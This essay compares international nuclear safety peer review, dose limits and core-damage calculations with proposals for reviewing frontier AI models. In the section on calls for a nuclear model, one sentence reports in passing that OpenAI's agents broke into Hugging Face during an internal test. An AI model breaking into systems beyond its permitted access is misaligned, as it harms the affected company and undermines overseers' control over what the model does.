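# Common hazard measures and the international safety review of AI

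## What an international safety review compares

In an international safety review, foreign experts examine how a country handles a dangerous technology. Nuclear power has had such reviews for decades, and since 2023 company heads and researchers have proposed similar reviews for advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

A reviewer of a nuclear reactor can refer to limits on radiation dose, estimates of how often an accident would damage the core, and safety standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation in the United Nations system that promotes peaceful nuclear use and manages its risks. A reviewer of an AI model finds competing definitions of what makes a model dangerous, thresholds that each company wrote for itself, and test results that vary with how the tester set up the test. People who want international review of AI disagree about how much this difference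 matters.

### How a nuclear peer review runs

International safety review in the nuclear field is called peer review. Qualified outsiders examine the safety arrangements of a country, regulator or operator, and they can recommend changes but not compel them. When the IAEA reviews a power plant, it sends an Operational Safety Review Team, or OSART.

According to the IAEA's *Preparing for an OSART mission*, a government writes to the agency to invite a mission 18 to 24 months ahead, and about a year before the visit the team leader spends three days at the plant explaining the method and settling arrangements. The plant assesses itself and sends the team a package of documents at least a month in advance. Then up to 16 outside experts, none of them from the host country, spend three weeks on site with the IAEA's own team leaders, reading procedures, interviewing staff and watching people work.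 The IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* defines three grades of finding. A recommendation names an improvement the plant should make, a suggestion identifies an opportunity to improve further, and a good practice is something outstanding and proven. About 18 months later, a few of the experts return to see what the plant has done about each issue.

The team compares the practice it observes with the IAEA's written safety standards. The IAEA's guide for host plants describes the visit as "neither a regulatory inspection nor audit against national codes and standards", and it requires the team to tie every recommendation and suggestion to a particular requirement in an IAEA safety standard. The host has a good deal of control. It agrees the scope beforehand and comments on the draft, and only the IAEA, the operator and the regulator see the report for the first 90 days, or longer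 if the host country wishes.

For example, an IAEA team finished its visit to Shin-Kori 2, a reactor in Busan, South Korea, in November 2026. IANS's *IAEA recommends safety improvements at S. Korean nuclear reactor in Busan* (2026) reports that the team recommended that the plant consider stronger industrial safety arrangements, better control of operational activities and firmer habits for preventing the spread of contamination. The team also praised a virtual training system in which field and control-room operators practise together. As IANS reported them, these findings were all qualitative.

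A sister programme, the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, reviews national regulators in the same way. In 2010 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, hosted 20 experts for two weeks, whose review produced 2 recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices. States have also let experts from rival states review their regulators. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* describes a team with American and Russian experts that spent 12 days with the Chinese regulator at the Chinese government's request.

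### The four parts of a hazard measure

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a reactor core or an AI capability that helps someone attack a computer network. A hazard measure is a defined quantity, with a method for finding it, that expresses how large the hazard or risk is. Reviewers who want to use one must also agree on which harm they care about and how much of it is too much. A car's exhaust test has all four parts: a hazard, a measure, a harm and a limit. The figures below are for the basic test for petrol cars and come from *8. Nuisance*, a chapter of the British government's manual for the MOT, the country's roadworthiness test.

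1. The harm that counts: exhaust gases that foul the air people breathe.
2. The quantity: carbon monoxide as a percentage of the exhaust, and hydrocarbons in parts per million. (The tester also records a figure called lambda, which reflects the mix of air and fuel.)
3. The method of measurement: the tester gets the engine hot, checks that the analyser is clean, puts a probe in the exhaust, holds the engine at 2,500 to 3,000 revolutions per minute and takes the readings. The tester then lets the engine idle and reads the carbon monoxide again.
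4. The risk criterion, meaning the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable: at the higher speed, at most 0.2% carbon monoxide and 200 parts per million of hydrocarbons; at idle, at most 0.3% carbon monoxide.

Without a criterion, a reading of 1% carbon monoxide at idle can't be judged a pass or a fail. Under the manual, a privately imported 1995 car can qualify for a limit of 3.5% if the engine's maker confirms in a letter that the engine cannot meet the stricter limit. At 1%, that car would pass, but a modern car would fail the basic test. A missing criterion is probably the mildest way for a measure to fail, because two countries that share the other three parts can still see where they differ and by how much.

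Losing the measured quantity does more damage. British testers inspect diesel vehicles built before 1980 without a meter, by revving the engine and judging the smoke by eye. Garages do this every day, so inspection without a number is possible. But if two testers disagree about a van, they have no measurement to settle it, and nobody could use their verdicts to rank a thousand vans.

A gap in the first part is harder to notice because the test sheet looks to be in order. Newer diesels go through an instrumented test, with a limit for each age of vehicle, but the instrument measures the density of smoke and not nitrogen oxides, which are also a serious danger to health. An expert from a country where nitrogen oxides are a concern could read every British diesel certificate without learning how much of them the vehicles emit.

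An international safety review also compares test methods, because results can mislead even when everyone agrees on the harm, the unit and the limit. Car emissions certificates misled because the laboratory procedure did not resemble driving. Volkswagen sold approximately 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognised an official test and turned the full emission controls on only while it lasted. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the EPA, the US environmental regulator. Emissions could also exceed the limit on the road without cheating. The ICCT, a research organisation that studies vehicle pollution, gathered measurements of European diesels, most of them from portable equipment. Cars built to the "Euro 6" standard averaged 4.5 times the legal limit of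 80 milligrams per kilometre, and only one in ten would have met it on the road. The European Environment Agency (2016) attributed such gaps to an outdated test procedure, permitted "flexibilities" that let manufacturers optimise the test conditions, and various factors in everyday use.

AI testing has this weakness too. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that changing the prompts (the written instructions a tester gives a model) can significantly alter the model's results.

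### Outcome standards and process standards

The same car manual contains two types of rule. The limit of 0.2% carbon monoxide is an outcome standard, which sets a required result and lets the owner choose how to reach it, whether by fitting a new catalytic converter or a whole new engine. The garage must also check its equipment for leaks every day and keep a record of each passed test for three months. These are process standards, which specify what an organisation must do to manage risk without setting a level of risk it must reach.

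In practice, regulators mix the two. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan contrast the American nuclear regulator, which uses numerical benchmarks such as core damage frequency (the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year), with the British one, which relies less on numbers. The British regulator still requires a result, but no single figure defines it. An operator has to argue, in a document called a safety case, that any further cut in risk would cost far more than it was worth, and the regulator judges each plant separately.

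For AI the difference is easiest to see in two findings about one company. Take an imaginary developer, Corvane, which has just released a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. A team with an outcome standard might write:

> Corvane's newest model adds an estimated $40 million a year to the expected harm from network attacks. The agreed limit is $10 million. Corvane should bring the figure below the limit, by whatever means it chooses.

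A team with a process standard might write:

> Corvane's policy requires a test of network-attack ability before each release. The company released its newest model on 3 March and ran the test on 12 March. No manager had approved the exception. Corvane should give a named manager the power to hold back a release until the test is complete.

The outcome finding needs all four parts of a hazard measure. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. The $40 million might come from 2,000 extra attempts a year, a 1% chance of success and $2 million of damage per success. If a second team tests the model with different tools and puts the chance of success at 0.2%, expected harm falls to $8 million. Corvane is then under the limit and the finding no longer holds, although the model has not changed.

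The process finding is much more reliable, because any two teams that read Corvane's records will agree that the event dated 12 March came after the one dated 3 March. But the finding would be the same whether the model was dangerous or harmless, and a competitor with flawless records could be selling a far more dangerous model.

### The call for a nuclear model

Such a team would visit the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of others. Much of the relevant expertise outside these companies is in AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, whatever their official names. Scholefield and colleagues list Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having one by early 2025. The institutes' access to developers' models has depended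 at least partly on the developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the American and British institutes as based on voluntary agreements.

In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in the *Financial Times* a US-led forum that would set accepted safety standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he named the IAEA, aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. According to the Arabic version of the article, *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع* (Altman, 2026), countries would earn membership by following the forum's rules, and companies inside them would undergo periodic audits and certification in return for reliable access to advanced systems.

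Certification goes further than peer review, since an OSART team doesn't issue certificates and so can't withhold one. The IAEA also conducts stricter inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and talk of "an IAEA for AI" often confuses these inspections with peer review. Certification also requires strong tests. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's view, from 2024, that evaluations could not yet provide confident assurance that a system is safe.

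Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. He asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that OpenAI's written proposals that week included shared global measurements for classifying incidents, with the safety institutes helping to set the standards.

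*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and collects the common objections to the comparison: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private firms do much of the research, it changes fast, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz thinks the analogy is still useful, partly because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. For a review team, the disagreement about risks is the most difficult of these objections because it affects the first part of any hazard measure.

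### Two claims about common measures

A visiting team that can only make recommendations may be able to work with vaguer terms than a national law that imposes liability. Some people nonetheless think international review of AI is impossible without common measures, because a finding is a comparison, and a team whose members count different harms, or get different numbers from the same model, has nothing to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) came close to this view in a critique of OpenAI's plan for American legislation, which would attach liability. It objected that the plan depends on measurements and definitions that do not exist, that even capabilities for cyberattack or for chemical and biological weapons lack agreed evaluation methods, and that the plan would have a government institute develop them later, together with the firms being measured.

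The fallback claim is that process standards suffice until measures converge. Reviewers would look at whether Corvane ran its tests on time, who could stop a release and what happened after an incident, and they would postpone the question of how much risk is too much. This view assumes that a well-run process goes with a safer product, which the example of the immaculate competitor puts in doubt. It also assumes that measures will converge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems that lack scientific consensus from those where consensus exists and practice falls short. If the missing measures are mostly a problem of the first kind, convergence could take a long time.

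A single review that worked without common measures would refute the strong claim as it stands, but not the narrower claim that such a review cannot establish which of two developers is more dangerous. The fallback is harder to test because "suffice" depends on what the review is for. Advice that Corvane is free to reject needs much less support than a certificate that decides whether a country gets access to a model.

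## How radiation dose limits and core damage frequency are calculated

Nuclear regulators use dose limits for the radiation that workers and neighbours receive while a plant runs normally, and core damage frequency for possible accidents. Each figure comes from a long calculation whose inputs include both measurements and choices.

### Effective dose and the sievert

The absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in tissue divided by the tissue's mass, measured in grays (joules per kilogram). Absorbed dose alone doesn't predict harm well, because some types of radiation do more damage per gray than others and some organs develop cancer more readily. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity whose recommendations underlie most national radiation rules, accounts for these differences with two sets of weights. The equivalent dose is an organ's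 absorbed dose multiplied by a weight for the type of radiation. The effective dose is the sum of the organs' equivalent doses, each multiplied by a weight for that organ. Both are measured in sieverts (Sv), or more often in millisieverts (mSv).

Suppose a worker breathes in radioactive dust and the lungs absorb 1 milligray of alpha radiation. Alpha radiation has a weighting factor of 20, so the equivalent dose to the lungs is 20 mSv. The lungs have a weighting factor of 0.12, so the effective dose is 2.4 mSv if no other organ receives a dose. In principle, the worker faces about the same overall risk as someone who received 2.4 mSv spread evenly over the whole body. The ICRP describes the organ weighting factors as a simplified picture of each organ's share of the total harm from cancer and heritable disease.

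*The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) defines effective dose for a "Reference Person", not for any individual. The organ weights are averages over both sexes and all ages, so a woman of 25 and a man of 60 who breathe in the same dust have the same calculated effective dose, although their risks differ. The ICRP also fixes the body models and their parameters by convention. It knows these are imprecise, but regulators treat them as exact when they check compliance. Using the same fixed values is probably a large part of why different laboratories can agree on a dose.

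### From cancer risk to dose limit

ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* lists the international limits. Workers may receive an average of up to 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year. These limits exclude natural background radiation and do not apply to medical treatment or emergencies.

Separate limits protect the skin, the eyes, and the hands and feet from direct tissue damage, which occurs only above a threshold dose. These limits are fairly simple to set because they only have to be below the threshold. Scientists have not established a threshold for cancer, so setting a limit on effective dose requires deciding how much risk people should bear.

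The ICRP puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable disease at about 5% per sievert. The yearly risk at the public limit of 0.001 Sv is therefore 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in 100,000. A worker who received 20 mSv in a year would have a risk of 1 in 1,000 from that year's exposure. The IAEA's *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety* (1995), written by an advisory group to the agency's director general, gives a similar figure of a few chances in 100,000 of premature death for each year at the public limit. The ICRP judged that unacceptable risk begins at this level.

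The 5% comes largely from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, along with other exposed groups. Among the survivors, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligray, and below that the ordinary variation in cancer rates hides any effect. The ICRP assumes that the straight line continues to zero (the linear no-threshold model), and it halves the estimated risk of solid cancers at low doses. Nobody can easily check the assumption by counting cases. The NRC, in a rule it proposed in July 2026, cites an estimate that 20% of Americans will die of solid cancers. If 10,000 people each receive 10 mSv, the model predicts 5 extra deaths on top of about 2,000 that would happen anyway, and chance alone could easily move the 2,000 up or down by 40.

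Even if the 5% were exact, it would not determine the limit. When the NRC last rewrote its radiation rules, in 1991, it set the worker limit so that the risk of a fatal radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in industries without radiation. Around the same time, the ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year, which it still recommends. The NRC cited its regulatory experience as the reason for not doing the same, and the American limit is still 50 mSv.

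Even below the limits, the ICRP asks operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", taking economic and social factors into account. On 1 July, the NRC (2026) proposed to drop this principle, known as ALARA, but keep its dose limits. Fortune (2026) describes the replacement as a graded approach, in which precautions become stricter as a worker's dose approaches the limit. The NRC argues that ALARA has no clear stopping point, that inspectors can enforce it inconsistently, and that American operators differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose. The proposal would also let some workers exceed an annual limit if they stayed within a multi-year one. Two countries with the same unit and the same limit may therefore still set quite different requirements for their plants.

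### Core damage, release and harm

Core damage is too rare for anyone to estimate its frequency at a single plant by counting. Engineers instead use probabilistic safety assessment, which builds the rare accident out of more common failures whose rates they can observe. The IAEA's *Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992), by the same advisory group, describes three levels of analysis:

- Level 1 estimates how often accidents would damage the core.
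- Level 2 adds what happens next inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and estimates how often radioactive material would escape and how much.
- Level 3 follows the material through the air and the surroundings to the people it would harm.

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) surveyed more than twenty national organisations and found that Level 1 and Level 2 assessments are common for operating reactors, while Level 3 assessments are less common.

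A Level 1 analysis begins with an initiating event, something that upsets the plant and calls its safety systems into action. Imagine a reactor that loses its outside power supply once in ten years. It shuts down, but the core stays hot and needs cooling. The plant has emergency generators, which fail to start 1 time in 100. It has a pump that runs on the reactor's own steam and fails 1 time in 50, and an electric pump that needs the generators and fails 1 time in 200. Either pump can cool the core alone. Two sequences of failures leave the core without cooling:

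| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The generators fail, so the electric pump has no power, and the steam pump fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 2 in 100,000 |
| The generators start, but both pumps fail | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.005 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Core damage frequency | sum of the sequences | about 3 in 100,000 |

A real assessment does this for many initiating events. The failure rates come from the plant's own records where possible, and otherwise from databases of similar equipment elsewhere.

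The table is useful even to someone who doubts the total. Both sequences involve the steam pump, so halving its failure rate would halve the core damage frequency, while halving the electric pump's failure rate would cut it by only a sixth. The IAEA's advisory group considers relative conclusions of this kind more reliable than absolute ones. The early studies of the 1970s, for example, drew attention to accidents that start with a small leak of coolant. People had also hoped that the method would provide numerical standards for accepting or rejecting a plant, but this proved difficult because the results depended on the study's scope, its method and the analysts' judgement, and good data on individual plants were scarce.

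The multiplication in the table is correct only if the systems fail independently. Suppose a second team notices that the same crew maintains both pumps, and estimates that a mistake by the crew disables both 1 time in 2,000. This adds a sequence of 0.1 × 0.0005, or 5 in 100,000, and raises the total from 3 to 8 in 100,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Such failures are so rare that analysts have little data on them, and the advisory group thought that existing models often overestimated them. Two competent teams could easily disagree about whether the right figure was 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000. In this example, that choice changes the total by 4.5 in 100,000, which is more than everything else in the table combined.

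### How the United States set its safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy on how much risk a nuclear plant may add for people living nearby. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, meaning death soon after a very high dose, should be at most 0.1% of a person's risk of dying in other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The 0.1% was a social judgement. According to *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018), it came out of public comments and workshops, and many industry commenters wanted 1%.

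Kim and Kim put the annual American risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 and the risk of death from cancer at about 19 in 10,000. The limits are 0.1% of these risks, which is about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for death from cancer. The limit for prompt death applies to an individual within a mile of the plant's boundary, and the limit for cancer applies to one within ten miles.

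Comparing a plant with these goals directly would take a Level 3 analysis, which is costly and uncertain. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes that engineers can calculate sooner: a core damage frequency of at most 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and a large early release frequency of at most 1 in 100,000. A large early release is, roughly, a large escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave. A study of five American plants linked these substitutes to the goals. In its worst results, a person within a mile had a 3% chance of prompt death after a large early release, and a person within ten miles had a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer after core damage.

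- Prompt death: 1 in 100,000 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million a year, against a goal of 5 in 10 million.
- Cancer: 1 in 10,000 × 0.004 = 4 in 10 million a year, against a goal of 2 in a million.

A plant that meets both stand-ins should therefore meet both goals. By this calculation, core damage could be five times as frequent as its stand-in allows before the plant broke the cancer goal. The invented reactor, with a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000, would pass easily. If its containment failed early in one core damage accident out of ten, a neighbour's risk of prompt death would be 9 in 100 million a year. With the second team's figure of 8 in 100,000, the reactor would still pass, but it would only narrowly meet the core damage stand-in.

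These goals cover only deaths among individuals who live near the plant, not evacuation or abandoned land. The IAEA's advisory group illustrated the effect of this omission in 1995 with an accident that would give a neighbour 100 mSv, and so a 5 in 1,000 chance of eventual death. A rule that capped each person's risk of death at 1 in 100,000 a year would allow such an accident with a yearly probability of 2 in 1,000, or a chance of nearly one in ten over a plant's 40-year life. Each accident would probably require food bans or other countermeasures, and the group doubted that the public would tolerate this. It suggested a yearly probability of at most 1 in 10,000 for accidents that need even simple local countermeasures, which is 20 times stricter. For larger accidents, it thought disruption to society would set a much stricter limit than individual risk would.

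The group also warned against treating probability multiplied by deaths as a forecast. An accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 that would kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of one death a year, but in any year the toll would be either zero or about 1,000.

### What the calculations leave out

The IAEA's advisory group reported in 1992 that, for proven types of reactor, the 90% confidence range for core damage frequency spanned about a factor of ten. For the invented reactor, the range could run from 1 in 100,000 to nearly 1 in 10,000, which is just below the American objective. The Level 2 range could span several factors of ten, because nobody had a good model of how a core melts or a containment fails, and Level 3 added somewhat more uncertainty. The group recommended comparing any limit with a cautious figure from the upper end of the range, such as the 95th percentile.

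These ranges covered only what the analysts had included in their models. In 1992 most assessments left out earthquakes, storms and tsunamis. When analysts did include them, these hazards often contributed a lot to the total, but with an uncertainty so large that the group considered it meaningless to add them to the other sequences. Nearly all assessments also assumed a reactor at full power, which was thought to be the worst case, and so left out shutdowns, when crews take safety equipment apart for maintenance and the containment may be open. Assessments have become broader since then, as Gordon and colleagues report, and some national criteria now explicitly cover external hazards and shutdown states. Reviewers still have to check what a figure includes before comparing it with another plant's.

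Human error is harder to include in the calculation. Analysts can estimate how often an operator will skip a step in a written procedure. It is much harder to estimate how often an operator will misread the situation and do something no procedure mentions, because the possible wrong actions are endless. Simulator experiments help, but the participants know they are not in danger.

Core damage frequency also applies to one reactor at a time. A site with six reactors, each at 3 in 100,000 a year, would have a combined frequency of about 18 in 100,000 a year if their accidents were independent. But a flood can disable all six at once, and one accident six times the size adds the same amount to the sum as six separate accidents. Gordon and colleagues list multi-reactor sites and spent fuel pools among the problems regulators are still working on.

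A very small calculated probability may have no data to support it. Multiplying moderate failure rates together can easily produce a probability of one in a billion. In its 1995 report for the IAEA, the advisory group advised against claiming a total accident frequency much below one in a million per year, because nobody can be sure they have not overlooked other accident sequences that are just as unlikely.

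The accident record provides a rough check on these calculations. Over roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, accidents have severely damaged the cores of five large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Some fuel also melted in a few smaller and earlier reactors. Counting only the five large reactors, the rate is 1 per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the advisory group's target of 1 per 10,000 for existing plants.

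However, the five cases came from only three separate accidents, because a single tsunami caused three of them. If the true average were 1 in 10,000, we would expect two accidents over 20,000 reactor-years, and the standard formula for rare independent events gives about a one in three chance of three or more. The record is therefore compatible with the target. It is much less compatible with a fleet-wide average of 3 in 100,000, which would make the chance of three or more accidents about 2%. Many of those reactor-years belong to older designs, and operators have improved their plants after each accident, so the record can't establish the figure for any one plant today.

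An assessment of Chernobyl before the accident might not have helped much. A single system controlled the nuclear reaction there, and its malfunction could destroy every barrier at once. The IAEA's advisory group concluded that the calculated probability of a disaster would have depended almost entirely on the estimates for human error and for a common-cause failure in the control system.

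## How far nuclear peer review relies on common numbers

No treaty sets a core damage frequency that nuclear plants must stay below. Countries choose their own figures, though some have none. In Gordon and colleagues' overview for the risk working group of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, national criteria range from 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year to 1 in a million.

### One reactor under different national criteria

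The hypothetical reactor, with a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000, passes easily in the United States. The table shows whether it would pass in other countries if it were an existing plant. Regulators or the law set the criteria, except where the table lists operators as the source.

| Result at 3 in 100,000 | Criteria that apply to an existing plant |
|---|---|
| Meets the criterion | Target of 1 in 10,000: United States, Japan, China, South Korea, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Czech Republic (operators). Limit of 1 in 10,000: Hungary, Taiwan (operators) |
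| Meets the limit, misses the target | Limit of 1 in 10,000 and target of 1 in 100,000: Switzerland, Canada (operators) |
| Misses the target | Finland (1 in 100,000), Italy (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) |
| Exceeds the limit | Mexico (1 in 100,000), India and the Netherlands (1 in a million) |
| Depends on the operator | Sweden (operators' targets run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) |

France has no figure for existing plants and asks operators to narrow the gap between old plants and the objectives for new ones. Poland has a figure for new plants only. The hypothetical reactor would do much worse if it were new, because eleven countries have a figure specifically for new plants and it would miss all of them.

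The second team's estimate of 8 in 100,000 leaves every row of the table unchanged. Moving this reactor from Texas to Mexico matters more than the dispute over how often one maintenance crew disables both pumps.

The difference between a limit and a target is unclear. Gordon and colleagues tabulate the Indian and French figures as limits, but they also list both countries among those that treat their numbers as indicative. The figures also differ in what they cover. France's limit for new plants, 1 in 100,000, covers every cause except malicious acts, including human error, technical failure and outside hazards, while its target of 1 in a million covers only accidents that begin inside the plant.

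Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria, although Sweden requires its operators to define and justify their own. Britain's regulator has no core damage figure in the survey and instead uses targets for harm to people. For example, the risk of an accident that kills 100 people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year and ideally below 1 in 10 million. The Dutch criterion for such an accident works out at 1 in 10 million, the same as the British ideal, but it counts only deaths from the direct effects of high doses, not later cancers.

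Countries also disagree about how much a change to a plant may raise its risk. Suppose the operator of the invented reactor wants to make a change that would raise its core damage frequency by 5 in 10 million. South Korea's criteria would allow it. Slovenia's limit is five times lower, and Hungary allows no increase in risk.

The phrase "large release" has no single definition. Finland and Japan draw the line at 100 terabecquerels (100 trillion radioactive decays per second) of caesium-137, a long-lived substance that contaminates land. Canada also counts any release that forces long-term relocation. Czech operators count a release of more than 1% of the core's caesium-137 within ten hours of fuel damage. Hungary defines the term in words, without a number, and France refers to "unacceptable consequences" without defining them. If a core held 200,000 terabecquerels of caesium-137, the Czech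 threshold would be 2,000 terabecquerels. A release of 500 terabecquerels within a few hours of fuel damage would then count as large in Finland but not in the Czech Republic.

Gordon and colleagues nonetheless see "strong convergence" in practice on about 1 in 100,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for large releases. That seems fair for new plants, since ten of the eleven countries have a figure of 1 in 100,000. Convergence is harder to see for existing plants, because *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual international target for operating reactors as 1 in 10,000.

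The paper also explains why a common number might do little good. Japanese utilities already report core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, so they would meet a target of 1 in 10,000 without changing anything. A strict target of 1 in a million could be worse, because utilities might adjust their calculations, consciously or not, until the plants passed. Japan's regulator mostly comments on these calculations in general terms and does not check them rigorously, and foreign experts could hardly do so in a three-week visit.

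### Dose limits and the American reconsideration

Dose limits come closer to a common number, because many countries have adopted the values the ICRP recommends, but the American limit for workers differs. A worker who receives 40 mSv a year for five years accumulates 200 mSv, which is legal in the United States but twice the international limit for that period.

Even the number of millisieverts assigned to an exposure can depend on the country. The NRC based its current rules on the ICRP's 1977 recommendations and has not adopted the 2007 revision as a requirement. Between 1977 and 2007, the ICRP cut the weight it gives the reproductive organs in calculating effective dose from 0.25 to 0.08. If those organs alone absorb 10 milligrays of gamma radiation, the effective dose is 2.5 mSv with the old weight and 0.8 mSv with the new one.

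NRC staff have tried to narrow the gap. In 2012 they asked to start work on a lower worker limit, and the commissioners refused. The commissioners did let the staff try to update the methods of calculating dose, but most public comments were unfavourable, largely because of the cost, and the NRC dropped the project in 2016. In 2015, petitioners asked the agency to move in the opposite direction by abandoning the linear no-threshold model and doubling the worker limit to 100 mSv. The agency turned them down in 2021.

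In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model and the ALARA principle, and to consider fixed limits in their place. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order described the model and ALARA as lacking a "sound scientific basis". The NRC found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, and no alternative model ready for use in regulation. In July 2026 it therefore proposed a rule that would keep a linear model and the existing dose limits but remove ALARA.

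The public could comment until 31 August. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule, so for now the old rules apply.

The proposal may conflict with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty in this field. Article 15 requires each party to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable and below "prescribed national dose limits". Each country therefore sets its own limits, but all are bound by the qualitative principle, which the NRC wants to remove from its rules. The NRC argues that its graded approach still amounts to "optimisation" as the IAEA's standards describe it, and so satisfies Article 15. A foreign reviewer who disagreed would have to argue about the meaning of optimisation, and a shared unit of dose would be of little help in that argument.

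### What a review mission checks

The Netherlands and India have the strictest core damage limit in the survey. The Netherlands has one nuclear power plant, at Borssele, which an IAEA team visited from 23 January to 9 February 2023. The IAEA carried out a follow-up mission in May 2025, and its *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2025) covers both visits.

The IAEA says the team judged the plant against the agency's safety standards and put more emphasis on how well the safety programmes worked than on their content on paper. It also says that such a mission is neither a design review nor a substitute for an exhaustive assessment of the plant's safety. Borssele could therefore get an excellent report that does not establish whether it meets the Dutch limit of 1 in a million, which is for the Dutch regulator to judge.

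The experts reach their findings through conversation as much as measurement. According to the IAEA, they write down what they observe, discuss it in detail with their counterparts at the plant and combine the results into technical notes, which the team leader uses to prepare the report.

Suppose an expert finds that 12 of the 40 gauges in a pump room are overdue for calibration. The relevant standard requires the operator to keep instruments calibrated, so the team recommends a better calibration programme. The count is evidence for the finding, but no standard sets how many overdue gauges are too many. The team has to judge whether 12 overdue gauges are enough for a recommendation or only a suggestion, and another team might well grade the same gauges differently under the same paragraph of the standard.

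Some findings could depend on a number in the stricter sense. The IAEA's radiation protection standard includes the ICRP's dose limits, so a review team could report that a country's dose limit for workers is too high. The findings that reach the press don't seem to depend on numbers. For example, none of the four that IANS reported from the mission to Shin-Kori 2 does.

Reviews of regulators look similar. In November 2024, 16 experts from 15 countries examined Bulgaria's regulator and made 15 recommendations and 29 suggestions. BTA, the Bulgarian news agency, lists their subjects as national safety policy, budget and staffing, and improvements to regulation. No international figure defines how much money a regulator needs.

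The numbers these missions produce are counts of findings. A mission to Britain's regulators in 2019 made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. By the follow-up, the British had dealt with 19 of the recommendations and 10 of the suggestions, and the visitors added six new findings, according to World Nuclear News' *UK strengthens nuclear regulation, IAEA mission finds*. Such counts show whether a country acts on advice. They are useless for ranking countries, because the totals depend on what each team examined and how it divided up its comments. The British regulators received 43 findings, the Bulgarian regulator 44, and the American regulator 22 in 2010.

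Operators also review one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which they founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl accident. Its teams visit members' plants and keep their reports confidential. Some reviews take place before a plant starts operating. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) describes the IAEA's version, which ideally happens in the six months before the plant first loads fuel, when the procedures exist, the staff have been trained and some systems are running. The plant has no operating record yet, so the reviewers can judge only whether its people and procedures are ready.

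WANO collects common numbers for operating plants, including unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation and workers' collective radiation dose. These may be the best example of common measures in nuclear peer review. They count ordinary events that every plant can record in the same way, so they avoid the modelling disputes over core damage frequency, but they are only an indirect guide to the risk of a rare and severe accident.

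### Why the treaty commits countries to principles

The preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, describes it as a commitment to apply fundamental safety principles rather than "detailed safety standards". Parties' duties include having a regulator that is separate from the promoters of nuclear power, assessing the safety of their plants and preparing for emergencies. Every three years they submit national reports and criticise one another's. *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards* (Hibbs, 2015) explains that when many parties raise the same concern about a country, that country may need to make changes.

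The negotiators worked in the early 1990s, just after the Soviet Union broke up. Western governments were especially worried about Soviet-designed reactors in Russia and eastern Europe. Some were of the Chernobyl type, and some early pressurised-water plants lacked full containment. The countries that ran them needed the electricity. Detailed standards strict enough to satisfy the West would have put these plants in breach from the first day, giving their governments good reason not to join. Standards the plants could meet would have given international approval to reactors many negotiators wanted closed.

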